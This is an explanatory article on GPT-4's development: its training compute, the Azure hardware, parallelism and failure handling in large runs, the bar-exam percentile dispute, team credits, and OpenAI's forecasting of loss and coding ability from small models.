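# How OpenAI built GPT-4, 2022 to 2023: the training run, its cost, its testing and its secrecy

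## What GPT-4 was and when it was built

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text. The American company OpenAI trained it in 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It belongs to a series that OpenAI began in 2018. Its predecessors were GPT-3, from 2020, and GPT-3.5, an improved version that OpenAI used to build the chatbot ChatGPT. Unlike them, GPT-4 could take images as well as text as input, and it answered in text. OpenAI later gave related names to other models, such as GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024), but GPT-4 without a suffix is the model of March 2023.

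OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on dozens of tests but did not disclose its size, its hardware or how much computation it took to train. Outsiders have tried to estimate these, starting from a few basic facts about how labs build such models.

### How a lab makes a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, engineers feed it a very large body of text and compare its probabilities at each position with the token that actually came next. They measure the error with the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 at that position and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6, so a lower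 loss is better. After each batch of text, an algorithm works out whether raising or lowering each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would have reduced the loss, and changes them all slightly in that direction. The model picks up grammar and facts about law, French or Python without anyone writing them in by hand, because they make the next token easier to predict.

GPT-3 is a useful comparison because OpenAI described it in detail. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each. The smallest had 125 million parameters and the largest, GPT-3 itself, had 175 billion. GPT-3 was trained on batches of 3.2 million tokens, so its parameters were adjusted roughly a hundred thousand times. About 60% of its training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that the team filtered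 from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from a second collection of web text, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. The team sampled more heavily from the sources it thought best, so GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. Across the eight models, the loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose, and OpenAI later relied on this pattern when it planned GPT-4.

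A bug in the team's filter left some text in GPT-3's training data that overlapped with the tests they meant to use on the model. They found the mistake but did not train GPT-3 again because of the cost. This matters for GPT-4 because a lab more or less gets only one try at a training run of this scale.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run. Its unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. Brown and colleagues used a simple rule to estimate it. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much as the prediction, so another 4. That gives

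C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For GPT-3 the sum is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) has almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³. A machine that performed a quadrillion operations every second would need nearly ten years to get through them.

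The same table lists DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, well under half of GPT-3's number, but took more compute, 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to its compute unless the amount of training text is also known. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times the compute of GPT-3, and was the largest model in the table for the year OpenAI trained GPT-4.

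Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it wrote that the base model needed careful prompting just to get it to answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, the company used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. This stage changes how the model responds much more than what it is able to do. In OpenAI's tests for its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the finished model did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions.

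### From 2021 to 2026

The project has no exact starting date. At the launch in March 2023, OpenAI wrote that it had spent the past two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which puts the beginning at around March 2021. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago", or around early 2022, as a trial run of the new system. The GPT-4 run came after that.

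Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, wrote on 8 August 2026 that GPT-4 had finished training exactly four years earlier. He presumably meant pretraining, since the company spent six months before the release adjusting the model's behaviour. If both statements are right, the main run took place in the spring and summer of 2022, within a window of perhaps five months. GPT-4's knowledge of the world largely stops at September 2021, because most of the text it learned from was written by then.

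When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, GPT-4's base model had existed for more than three months, but ChatGPT ran on an older model. Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its search assistant, Bing Chat, in February 2023. On 14 March, just over seven months after training ended, OpenAI announced GPT-4 and opened it to paying ChatGPT subscribers, with a cap on use, and to developers on a waiting list.

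GPT-4 remained available for a fairly long time for a model of its kind. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4o in ChatGPT at the end of April 2025 but continued to sell it to developers through its API, the interface by which other software calls the company's models. OpenAI had at first promised to support the original March 2023 version only until mid-June 2023, but kept it running until 26 March 2026, according to the schedule in the company's *Deprecations*. It shut down the June 2023 update, the last remaining version of GPT-4 proper, on 23 October 2026.

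### Scores against GPT-3.5

OpenAI measured GPT-4 mostly against GPT-3.5, in two ways. It gave the finished assistant exams written for people, and it gave the base model the standard benchmarks of the field. Some of the results that OpenAI published were these:

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (US law licence) | 298 / 400 | 213 / 400 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 163 | 149 |
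| AP Calculus BC (advanced school mathematics) | 4 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval (writing short Python programs) | 67.0% | 48.1% |

In March 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of every other public model on MMLU. The best model from another lab had scored 70.7% under comparable conditions and 75.2% with tuning for the test. GPT-4's gains were uneven. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on either of the AP English exams or on the writing part of the GRE, the American graduate admission test, and in competitive programming it stayed below the 5th percentile of human contestants.

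Questions from such tests may appear in a model's pretraining data. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam problems did, so the company also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference between the models "can be subtle" in casual conversation. Human judges who did not know which model had written which answer preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts.

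### The bar exam dispute

Most of the publicity focused on the claim that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers", while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. The Uniform Bar Exam is a two-day, twelve-hour test that many US states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks.

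Two law professors from outside OpenAI, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, gave GPT-4 the bar exam with two colleagues from the legal software company Casetext. The final version of their study, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), reports that the model got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, against 49.2% for ChatGPT and 68.0% for the average human candidate. Two of the team graded the written answers and gave them 4.2 out of 6. The total score was 297, one point below OpenAI's figure and well above the states' pass marks, which range from 260 to 273.

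The body that writes the bar exam publishes no distribution of scores, so any percentile is an estimate. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, reports that none of the sources OpenAI cited for its percentiles contained anything on this exam. A footnote in the draft of the Katz study did estimate a percentile, using a chart from "a recent exam administration". A chart for Illinois in February 2019 gives roughly OpenAI's percentile.

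February is an odd month to choose, because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time, and repeaters score much lower. Martínez compared GPT-4's score with those of other groups and put it at about the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July, about the 62nd of first-timers, and the 45th of those who passed (48th in the paper's abstract). The estimates for first-timers and for those who passed are approximate, because they assume that scores follow a bell curve, with a spread that Martínez had to infer from pass rates. On the written half alone, GPT-4 scored at about the 42nd percentile of first-timers and the 15th of those who passed.

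Martínez also reran the multiple-choice part fifty times and got 75.6%, practically identical to the original score. The score for the written half was less well supported. The graders had no official marking scheme and no training as bar examiners, and at first they knew whose work they were marking. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland, but nobody outside the state's board knows what marks those answers received.

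When Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) covered an early version of the critique, Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile estimate. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and used exam results from before the pandemic, which they thought had hurt students' learning. OpenAI did not immediately respond. Neither of Katz and Bommarito's reasons addresses Martínez's objection about who sits the exam in February, which seems clearly right. In the main text of their final version, Katz and colleagues compare GPT-4's total score with the states' pass marks, and they concede that they could not reproduce the official grading.

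Even by Martínez's method, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates and GPT-4 at about the 62nd, which is still a very large improvement for one generation of model. But the claim that GPT-4 outperformed nine in ten of the people who take the exam does not hold.

### Four grades of evidence

Martínez could check OpenAI's percentile because some bar exam statistics are public. Most of what happened inside the GPT-4 project has no such outside record, and the evidence varies in quality. It comes from OpenAI's own statements, the accounts of named people, leaks, and outside calculations.

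OpenAI's own statements are mostly in the technical report, the launch post and the system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards. The company knew the facts and published these documents under its own name, but it also chose what to leave out. The top-10% claim shows that an official figure can have very little evidence behind it. When an account comes from a named person, such as Brockman's date for the end of training, that person is accountable for it. But some of these accounts were given years later, and participants have their own reasons for favoring one version of events.

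Leaks are weaker evidence. An anonymous source may have read a number in an internal document or heard it from a colleague, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. Much of what circulates about GPT-4's size and design came from such sources. Outside calculations are easier to check because anyone can redo them, as with estimates of training compute that use the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. But the rule requires a parameter count and a token count, and OpenAI has published neither for GPT-4, so an estimate that takes them from a leak is no more reliable than the leak.

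## Building the computer, the training software and the team

Before training GPT-4, OpenAI replaced nearly everything it had used to train GPT-3. The main reason, according to its technical report, was that a model of GPT-4's size costs too much to train repeatedly with different settings, such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the parameters), to find which work best. Researchers can do this with small models, so OpenAI wanted hardware and software that behaved the same way at every scale. Engineers could then use small models to predict how the large one would perform.

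OpenAI also needed thousands of chips that could work as one machine, and software to divide the work among them, because GPT-4 was too large to train on a single chip. The A100, the Nvidia chip that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, one A100 would need 32 years to do the computation used to train GPT-3, and GPT-4 took far more. GPT-3 would not fit in one A100's memory either. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the usual training algorithm keeps two running averages for every parameter, which add another 1,400 gigabytes at four bytes each. The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters and averages alone would take 22 chips.

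### The supercomputer in Azure

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and agreed to build it a supercomputer. Dina Bass of Bloomberg reported in a March 2023 story, republished by TechCentral, that Microsoft initially had nothing like what OpenAI needed and was not sure it could add something so big to its Azure cloud service without breaking the service. Its engineers eventually connected tens of thousands of Nvidia A100 chips. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, would not give the cost but told Bass it was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars.

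All the chips in a training run start work at the same moment, whereas an ordinary cloud data center runs many unrelated jobs whose power demands roughly even out. Guthrie compared the effect on the power supply to turning on a microwave, a toaster and a vacuum cleaner together in one kitchen. Microsoft had to rethink where it placed the servers and their power supplies. It cooled the servers with outside air in cool climates and evaporation in hot ones.

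The network was just as important. At certain points in every training step, the chips exchange their results, an operation called allreduce, and none of them can start the next piece of work until the exchange has finished. Microsoft linked the chips with InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in scientific supercomputers. In an account Microsoft published in March 2023, Nidhi Chappell, who led the product side of this work, said that even the makers of the chips and the network equipment had not tested them at such a scale, so nobody knew for certain that the hardware would hold up.

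OpenAI says on its product page that it trained GPT-4 on Azure supercomputers, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published how many chips the run used. The "tens of thousands" figure dates from March 2023, seven months after GPT-4 finished training, and Microsoft added chips to its clusters gradually, so the figure can't be taken as the number used in the run.

In April 2025 OpenAI published a discussion among staff who had worked on GPT-4.5, a much larger model. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that GPT-4.5 needed more computing power than any one cluster could supply and that the team had to change its software to train across several (quoted in Glenn Lockwood's notes *GPT-4.5*). His remark suggests that GPT-4 had fitted into a single cluster. Greg Brockman said in a September 2026 interview that OpenAI did not train a model on more than 100,000 chips until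 Astra that year, according to a summary by Bu Shuqing (2026) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

### Splitting one model across thousands of chips

On 9 June 2022, when GPT-4's main run was probably under way, Brockman and a colleague, Lilian Weng, published OpenAI's *Techniques for training large neural networks* (2022), a guide to the software side of the problem. It covers methods used across the field and does not mention GPT-4. OpenAI has never disclosed how it divided GPT-4 among its processors, but a run of that size almost certainly combined the methods in the guide. One example of such a combination is the arrangement Nvidia engineers had worked out for a model of GPT-3's size on 1,024 A100s.

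Tensor parallelism divides the work most finely. A language model is a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and most of the work in each layer is multiplying large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result depends only on one row of the first table and one column of the second. Engineers can therefore give each of eight chips an eighth of the second table's columns, have all eight calculate at once, and join the results. But the chips have to exchange results within every layer, so engineers usually split the work this way only among chips in the same server, where the connections are fastest.

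Pipeline parallelism divides the stack of layers instead. In Nvidia's arrangement eight groups of eight chips would hold twelve layers each. The first group takes the text through layers 1 to 12 and hands its results to the second group, which takes them through layers 13 to 24, and so on to the top. The corrections then travel back down in the opposite order. If the groups handled the whole batch of text at once, only one of them would be working at any moment and the other seven would wait. Engineers call these idle stretches bubbles. To shrink them they cut the batch into small portions, or microbatches, so that the first group can start on the second portion while the second group is busy with the first. With p groups and m portions, the last group finishes its final portion after m + p − 1 turns, of which each group has worked m. The idle share is

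(p − 1) / (m + p − 1).

With eight groups and one portion, the chips are idle seven eighths of the time. With a hundred portions, they are idle for 7 turns in 107, or about 7% of the time.

Eight groups of eight chips, 64 in all, hold one complete copy of the model. Each chip stores about 2.7 billion parameters, which take up 27 gigabytes with their running averages and fit comfortably. The remaining chips hold further copies, an approach called data parallelism. Nvidia's 1,024 chips hold 16 copies, and each copy trains on a different sixteenth of the batch. If the batch has 3.2 million tokens, as GPT-3's did, each copy gets 200,000 tokens per step, or about a hundred passages of 2,048 tokens, enough to serve as the hundred portions above. After computing the corrections for each copy, the chips average them across all 16 and apply the same average to every copy, so the copies stay identical.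 Nvidia calculated that this arrangement would train a model of GPT-3's size in just over a month.

Because of the averaging, every chip has to wait for the slowest one. Weng and Brockman mention schemes that let the copies run ahead without waiting, but these make learning less efficient, and most engineers accept the delay. They also describe two common ways to save memory. Engineers can store numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which also speeds up the arithmetic, and they can discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed, which takes some extra computation. The guide also covers mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's blocks. According to leaks, GPT-4 uses this design.

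This takes a lot of custom software. OpenAI had its own programming language, Triton, for writing fast code for such chips, and its credits for GPT-4 list Phil Tillet as "Triton lead".

### GPT-3.5 as a trial run

Before committing to GPT-4, OpenAI tried out the new system on GPT-3.5. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that the trial let it fix "some bugs", which it has not identified, and improve its "theoretical foundations".

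The GPT-4.5 discussion gives an example of such a bug. During that run the team saw a crash perhaps once in a hundred steps, or once in a thousand. The team had a rule against leaving crashes unexplained, so they kept looking for the cause, even though a fault that rare is easy to blame on hardware. One of the bugs that caused problems in the run involved torch.sum, a standard function for adding up numbers, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*. The bug produced wrong results without any warning, and it could stay hidden for a long time because OpenAI's engineers wrote most of their code in Triton and used standard functions only in unusual cases.

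A short test on a few chips would probably never reveal a bug like that. Training GPT-3.5 let OpenAI look for such errors in a run where interruptions mattered less, and it also produced a usable model. OpenAI did large trial runs for GPT-4.5 too, but the team still had problems to solve after the main run began. At one point early in that run, their status tracker showed an estimate of two years to complete it, which fell as they fixed problems.

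### How a large run goes wrong

OpenAI has not released a log of the GPT-4 run, but Meta released one for a similar project. In late 2021 Meta trained OPT-175B, a copy of GPT-3 in size and general design, on 992 A100s. The run ended in January 2022, at about the time OpenAI was testing its own new system on GPT-3.5. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the run and its problems, and Meta published the engineers' logbook alongside it. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes, *OPT-175B*, the logbook has 114 pages and the chips were in Microsoft's Azure.

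The most common problem was machine failure. Because all the chips depend on one another, one failure stops the whole run. Engineers therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a complete copy of the parameters and everything else needed to resume the run. When a machine failed at Meta, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and restarted from the last checkpoint, losing all the work done since. Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts and estimate that software handled another 70 or more automatically. They swapped out over 100 machines in two months, and the run used only 124 at a time, with the standard eight chips in each.

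That is a restart about every 14 hours. The interruptions and the other problems described below took a great deal of time. Lockwood puts the run's total compute at 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP and says it lasted 63 days from start to finish. At the best speed Zhang and colleagues report, 147 trillion operations a second per chip, the same work would have taken 34 days.

Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. If one chip fails on average every H hours, N chips have a failure every H / N hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives the example of a chip that fails once in 50,000 hours, or about six years. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would have a failure every 30 minutes.

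Some hardware faults do not stop the run. A damaged chip may keep working but occasionally return a wrong number. In a system that averages the corrections from every copy of the model, an error made before the averaging changes every copy in the same way, so comparing the copies will not reveal it. A comparison can reveal an error made after the averaging, because the copies should be identical after every step and the faulty one will differ from the rest. Hardware faults, corrupted data, programming errors and mistakes in the machine learning itself can look much the same from outside, and OpenAI's staff said in the GPT-4.5 discussion that they had built systems to tell them apart.

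The loss is often what engineers see first. In a healthy run it falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, with a little noise. Sometimes it jumps within a few steps, which engineers call a loss spike. The loss may then drop back by itself or keep climbing while the model loses what it has learned. sam.onl (2026), which hosts a talk on the subject, lists frequent spikes in BLOOM and GLM-130B, two other large models of 2022.

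Meta's engineers found that they could usually rescue the run by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. They chose the checkpoint partly by looking at a scaling factor used in 16-bit training. Very small corrections would round to zero in 16 bits, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before calculating the corrections, then divides them by the same factor. If the numbers grow too large to store, it lowers the factor. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss got out of control, the factor tended to collapse toward zero and the outputs of the model's last layer shot up at about the same time. They therefore restarted from points where the factor was still at least 1 and after which those outputs went down.

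They also experimented during the run. Early on, they lowered the cap on the size of a single correction from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. They switched to a simpler rule for adjusting the parameters, saw progress stall, and switched back. A newer version of the software they used for tensor parallelism made the run steadier and faster. Before the main run, they had dropped parts of a public text collection because these seemed to cause instability in a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

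OpenAI hoped to avoid this kind of improvisation. Each mid-run change makes the result harder to forecast from smaller models trained without such changes.

### Was the GPT-4 run stable?

In the launch post, OpenAI called the GPT-4 run "(for us at least!) unprecedentedly stable". But according to an anonymous, unconfirmed leaked description of the model that circulated in mid-2023, the run suffered an enormous number of failures and OpenAI had to restart it from checkpoints repeatedly.

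The leak is plausible on this point, because any run of this size has many failures. The training run for Meta's Llama 3, a 2024 model, had 419 failures in 54 days on about 16,000 newer chips, by the count on sam.onl, or one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. The OPT-175B run had one for about every 14,000 hours. At those rates, 10,000 chips running for three months would have between 430 and 1,500 failures. The 10,000 is only an illustration, but the GPT-4 run must have had hundreds of failures with any likely number of chips.

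With good software, a training run can go well despite hundreds of failures, even if a machine fails every few hours. Meta's engineers had to intervene substantially by hand only three times in the Llama 3 run, and software handled the other failures. The chips spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*.

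Another possible meaning of "stable" is that the loss fell along the expected curve, without spikes or emergency changes to the settings. In the same sentence, OpenAI said GPT-4 was its first large model whose training performance it could predict accurately in advance, and training performance here means the loss. A run can be stable in this sense however many machines break, because restarting from a checkpoint only delays it. The phrase "for us at least" compares the run with OpenAI's earlier ones, which the company has not described.

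So both claims are probably true. They would conflict only if the failures had wasted so much time that OpenAI could not fairly call the run smooth, and according to the leak, the failures were partly responsible for the poor use of the chips. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the run's loss curve and a count of the restarts, as Meta did for OPT-175B, but until it does, the description "unprecedentedly stable" rests on OpenAI's own assessment.

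### Who built it

The technical report ends with three pages of credits, arranged like those of a film. They are the best public record of how OpenAI organized the project. It had six main groups, each with a list of core contributors:

| Group | Core contributors | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 18 | Jakub Pachocki |
| Long context (handling longer texts) | 4 | Łukasz Kaiser |
| Vision (image input) | 14 | four co-leads |
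| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 23 | John Schulman |
| Evaluation and analysis | 14 | none named |
| Deployment | 19 | none named |

Some people belonged to more than one group. Trevor Cai, for instance, was responsible for throughput (the speed of training) in the pretraining group and for execution in the vision group.

The jobs in the pretraining group match the things that go wrong in a large run. Christopher Berner led the work on the supercomputer, and Brockman led the work on infrastructure. Kyle Kosic was in charge of uptime and stability. Michael Petrov, with seven colleagues, was responsible for hardware correctness, which meant making sure the chips calculated correctly and was a separate job from keeping them running. Mikhail Pavlov was responsible for software correctness. Pachocki led the whole group and its work on optimization, which covers the settings and rules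 by which training adjusts the parameters.

OpenAI also credits 24 people with "training run babysitting", presumably the same kind of work that Meta's engineers recorded in their logbook. Fifteen of them were also core contributors to pretraining, so most of the people who watched the run had helped build the system. The three core contributors not on the list are Berner and two managers, David Farhi of the optimization team and Wojciech Zaremba of the dataset team. Staff who did this job for GPT-4.5 said they spent a lot of time looking at loss curves, and that about half of the things that alarmed them turned out to be harmless. One of them added that if fewer were harmless, they would not be looking closely enough.

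The credits list nine people separately for "babysitting", or monitoring, the vision training, which suggests that OpenAI taught the model to handle images in a separate run.

Brockman, the company's president, appears throughout the credits. He worked on the training infrastructure, hardware correctness and the API, helped monitor the training run, and wrote core software for the reinforcement learning group. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, are listed near the end under "additional contributions".

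Only three of the 18 core contributors to GPT-4's pretraining (Berner, Chris Hesse and Nick Ryder) had co-written the GPT-3 paper. Several of that paper's main authors, including Tom Brown, had since left to found a rival company, Anthropic. OpenAI had also hired from competitors. Cai had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and Jack Rae, who ran the research benchmarks for GPT-4, had been first author on the paper about Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model.

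### How many people it took

The pretraining section of the GPT-4 credits lists 68 different people, not quite three times the usual figure for GPT-3, which is about 25 of the 31 authors on its paper. Of the 68, 36 worked on the training data, including two members of the legal team, perhaps because OpenAI licensed some of the text. The full credits list about 284 people, more than ten times the GPT-3 figure, but they are a worse basis for comparing the work of building the two models. They include lawyers, press officers, designers and the people who ran the company's office systems, and much of the list covers turning the model into a product, which a research paper like the one on GPT-3 did not have to record.

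The list also omits the engineers who built the supercomputer and the people who rated the model's answers for RLHF. OpenAI thanks Microsoft there only as a company.

Altman said GPT-4 took "hundreds of people, almost all of OpenAI's effort", as quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* (2025). He said this in the GPT-4.5 discussion, where he asked the engineers how small a team could train GPT-4 again from scratch. Alex Paino, who had been second in charge of architecture and data for GPT-4, thought five to ten people could do it.

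Paino's estimate is believable if it counts only the people needed to run the training. By 2025 OpenAI had better software than it had used for GPT-4, written for a much bigger model, and it knew which settings worked. A small team could reuse all of this, but most of the effort in 2021 and 2022 had gone into creating it. The five to ten people would also have needed Microsoft's data center and a finished set of training data.

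## Predicting the result before the run

OpenAI could not afford to train GPT-4 several times to find the best settings, so it had to find them on small models. It also needed to predict GPT-4's loss, because the loss falls during almost any run, even one with a bug that makes the model worse. Engineers can spot such a bug only if they have worked out beforehand how low the loss should go.

That forecast had to come from small models as well. OpenAI uses the term "predictable scaling" for training methods that let results on small models predict the result on a large one. This is the only part of GPT-4's engineering that the technical report covers in any detail. The report gives the formulas used to forecast GPT-4's loss and its ability to write short programs.

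### The loss forecast

OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same methods as GPT-4, the largest with one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a curve to their final losses and extended the curve to the compute of the full run. The curve is a scaling law with the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c,

where L is the final loss and C the training compute.

The constant c is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however much compute a lab uses. It exists because some of what comes next in a text is impossible to predict. A programmer who needs a name for a counter may write "i", "n" or "count", and often nothing in the earlier code shows which. The other term, aCᵇ, is the part of the loss that more compute can reduce. The exponent b is negative, so this term shrinks as C grows, and b determines how fast. OpenAI measured compute in units of the GPT-4 run, so C = 1 for GPT-4. Because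 1 raised to any power is 1, a is GPT-4's reducible loss.

OpenAI did not publish a, b or c. The table below shows how the formula works, using the invented values a = 0.3, b = −0.08 and c = 1.0.

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Reducible loss, 0.3 × C^−0.08 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000,000 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.91 | 1.91 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.30 |

With these values, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 17% of the reducible loss, so halving that loss takes nearly 6,000 times as much compute.

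Suppose the engineers had only the runs at one millionth and one ten-thousandth of the full compute, and fitted a curve without the constant c. Between those two runs, the total loss falls by about 15% for a hundredfold increase in compute. If it kept falling at that rate for two more hundredfold steps, it would reach about 1.19. The true value in the example is 1.30, so engineers who expected 1.19 would waste part of the run looking for a nonexistent bug.

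Including c solves this problem but makes the fit more sensitive to small errors, because it now has to find three unknown numbers. With exact losses for the three small runs in the table, the formula gives the correct forecast of 1.30. If the measured loss for the largest of these runs is just 0.01 too high, the fitted value of c rises from 1.0 to about 1.10 and the forecast rises to 1.34, an error almost four times as large as the one in the measurement. More small runs and a less noisy test would both help.

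OpenAI took its test text from its internal codebase, which provided a large amount of text that was not in the training data. A model can do well on text it has already seen by memorizing it, and then any change to the training method that improves memorization looks like progress. According to Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT-4.5*, a member of OpenAI's staff said in the 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5 that the codebase was still the company's best test of this kind.

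OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of the run's own results. OpenAI reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

### Forecasting programming ability

Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.30 whether a model can write a working program. OpenAI wanted to forecast something easier to interpret, partly because knowing a model's abilities in advance would help with decisions about its safety and release. It chose HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem describes a Python function, the model writes the code, and a computer runs tests on it. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass.

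For a group of problems, OpenAI found that this relation held approximately:

−(average of log pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ,

where α and k are positive constants. To calculate the left-hand side, take the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, average the logarithms, and change the sign. For pass rates of 50%, 10% and 1%, the natural logarithms with the sign changed are 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, and their average is 2.53. A perfect score on every problem gives zero.

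Taking logarithms makes small models' improvements easier to see, so engineers can extrapolate the trend. If a model's pass rate on a hard problem rises from 0.1% to 1%, its average score hardly changes, but the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls from 6.9 to 4.6.

But the logarithm of zero is infinite, and small models often fail a hard problem every time. If a model fails 1,000 times out of 1,000, its true pass rate might be one in 2,000 or one in a million. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that a test with a given number of attempts cannot measure pass rates below one divided by that number. They also found that when models get many attempts at each problem, a small fraction of very hard problems can determine how the average success rate improves.

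OpenAI used only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was based on models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded its predictions before the run finished, using only information available before the run started.

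The technical report has a chart for the third-easiest bucket, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says the forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

OpenAI does not explain the miss. The formula may be part of the reason. It has no equivalent of the constant c, so the predicted pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows. But more compute may not fix some failures, such as those caused by an ambiguous description of what the function should do. These would matter most on easy problems, where few other failures are left.

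OpenAI predicted the average log pass rate within each bucket, but it published no forecast of GPT-4's overall HumanEval score. The method also cannot cover problems that small models never solve. A forecast would be most valuable for those problems, since they include anything that a large model can do and a small one cannot.

### A trend that reversed

On some tasks, the trend across small models gives the wrong prediction for a larger one. In 2022 a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One winning entry, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a decision by what was known at the time. In a typical question, a person accepts a bet with a 90% chance of losing $500 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The model must say whether taking the bet was the right decision, and the correct answer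 is no.

OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better than they did. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still.

OpenAI presents the case as evidence that some abilities remain hard to predict, and compares it to a recent finding by Jason Wei and colleagues that performance on such tasks can fall and then recover as models get larger. A plausible explanation is that judging a decision by its outcome is easier to learn from text than weighing the odds. Mid-sized models would then judge by the outcome, and only larger ones would weigh the odds. But this explanation came after the fact, and OpenAI could not have used it to predict how large a model had to be before performance recovered.

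### Copying settings from small models

Extending a curve from small models to a large one works only if the large model is equally well tuned. If GPT-4's learning rate had been badly wrong, its loss would have been above the curve. OpenAI needed a way to find good settings for a large model from experiments on small ones.

Yang, Hu and colleagues show in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) that the simplest way to set a large model's learning rate, reusing the best one found for a small model, usually fails. They trained simple image-recognition networks of different widths, where the width is the number of values each layer passes to the next. The best learning rate shifted by a factor of about ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results on the widest, or made its training break down.

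At the same learning rate, one training step changes the output of a wide layer far more than that of a narrow one, because each value in a layer is a weighted sum of all the values in the layer below. Before training, the parameters are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and a sum of n terms is typically about √n times the size of one term. Training adds corrections that line up with the data, so their effects add up instead of cancelling, and the change they cause grows in proportion to n.

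Lowering the learning rate for the whole model does not solve the problem, because the embedding, the table that converts each token into numbers, changes by about the same amount per step at any width. A rate low enough to keep the wide layers stable leaves the embedding barely learning.

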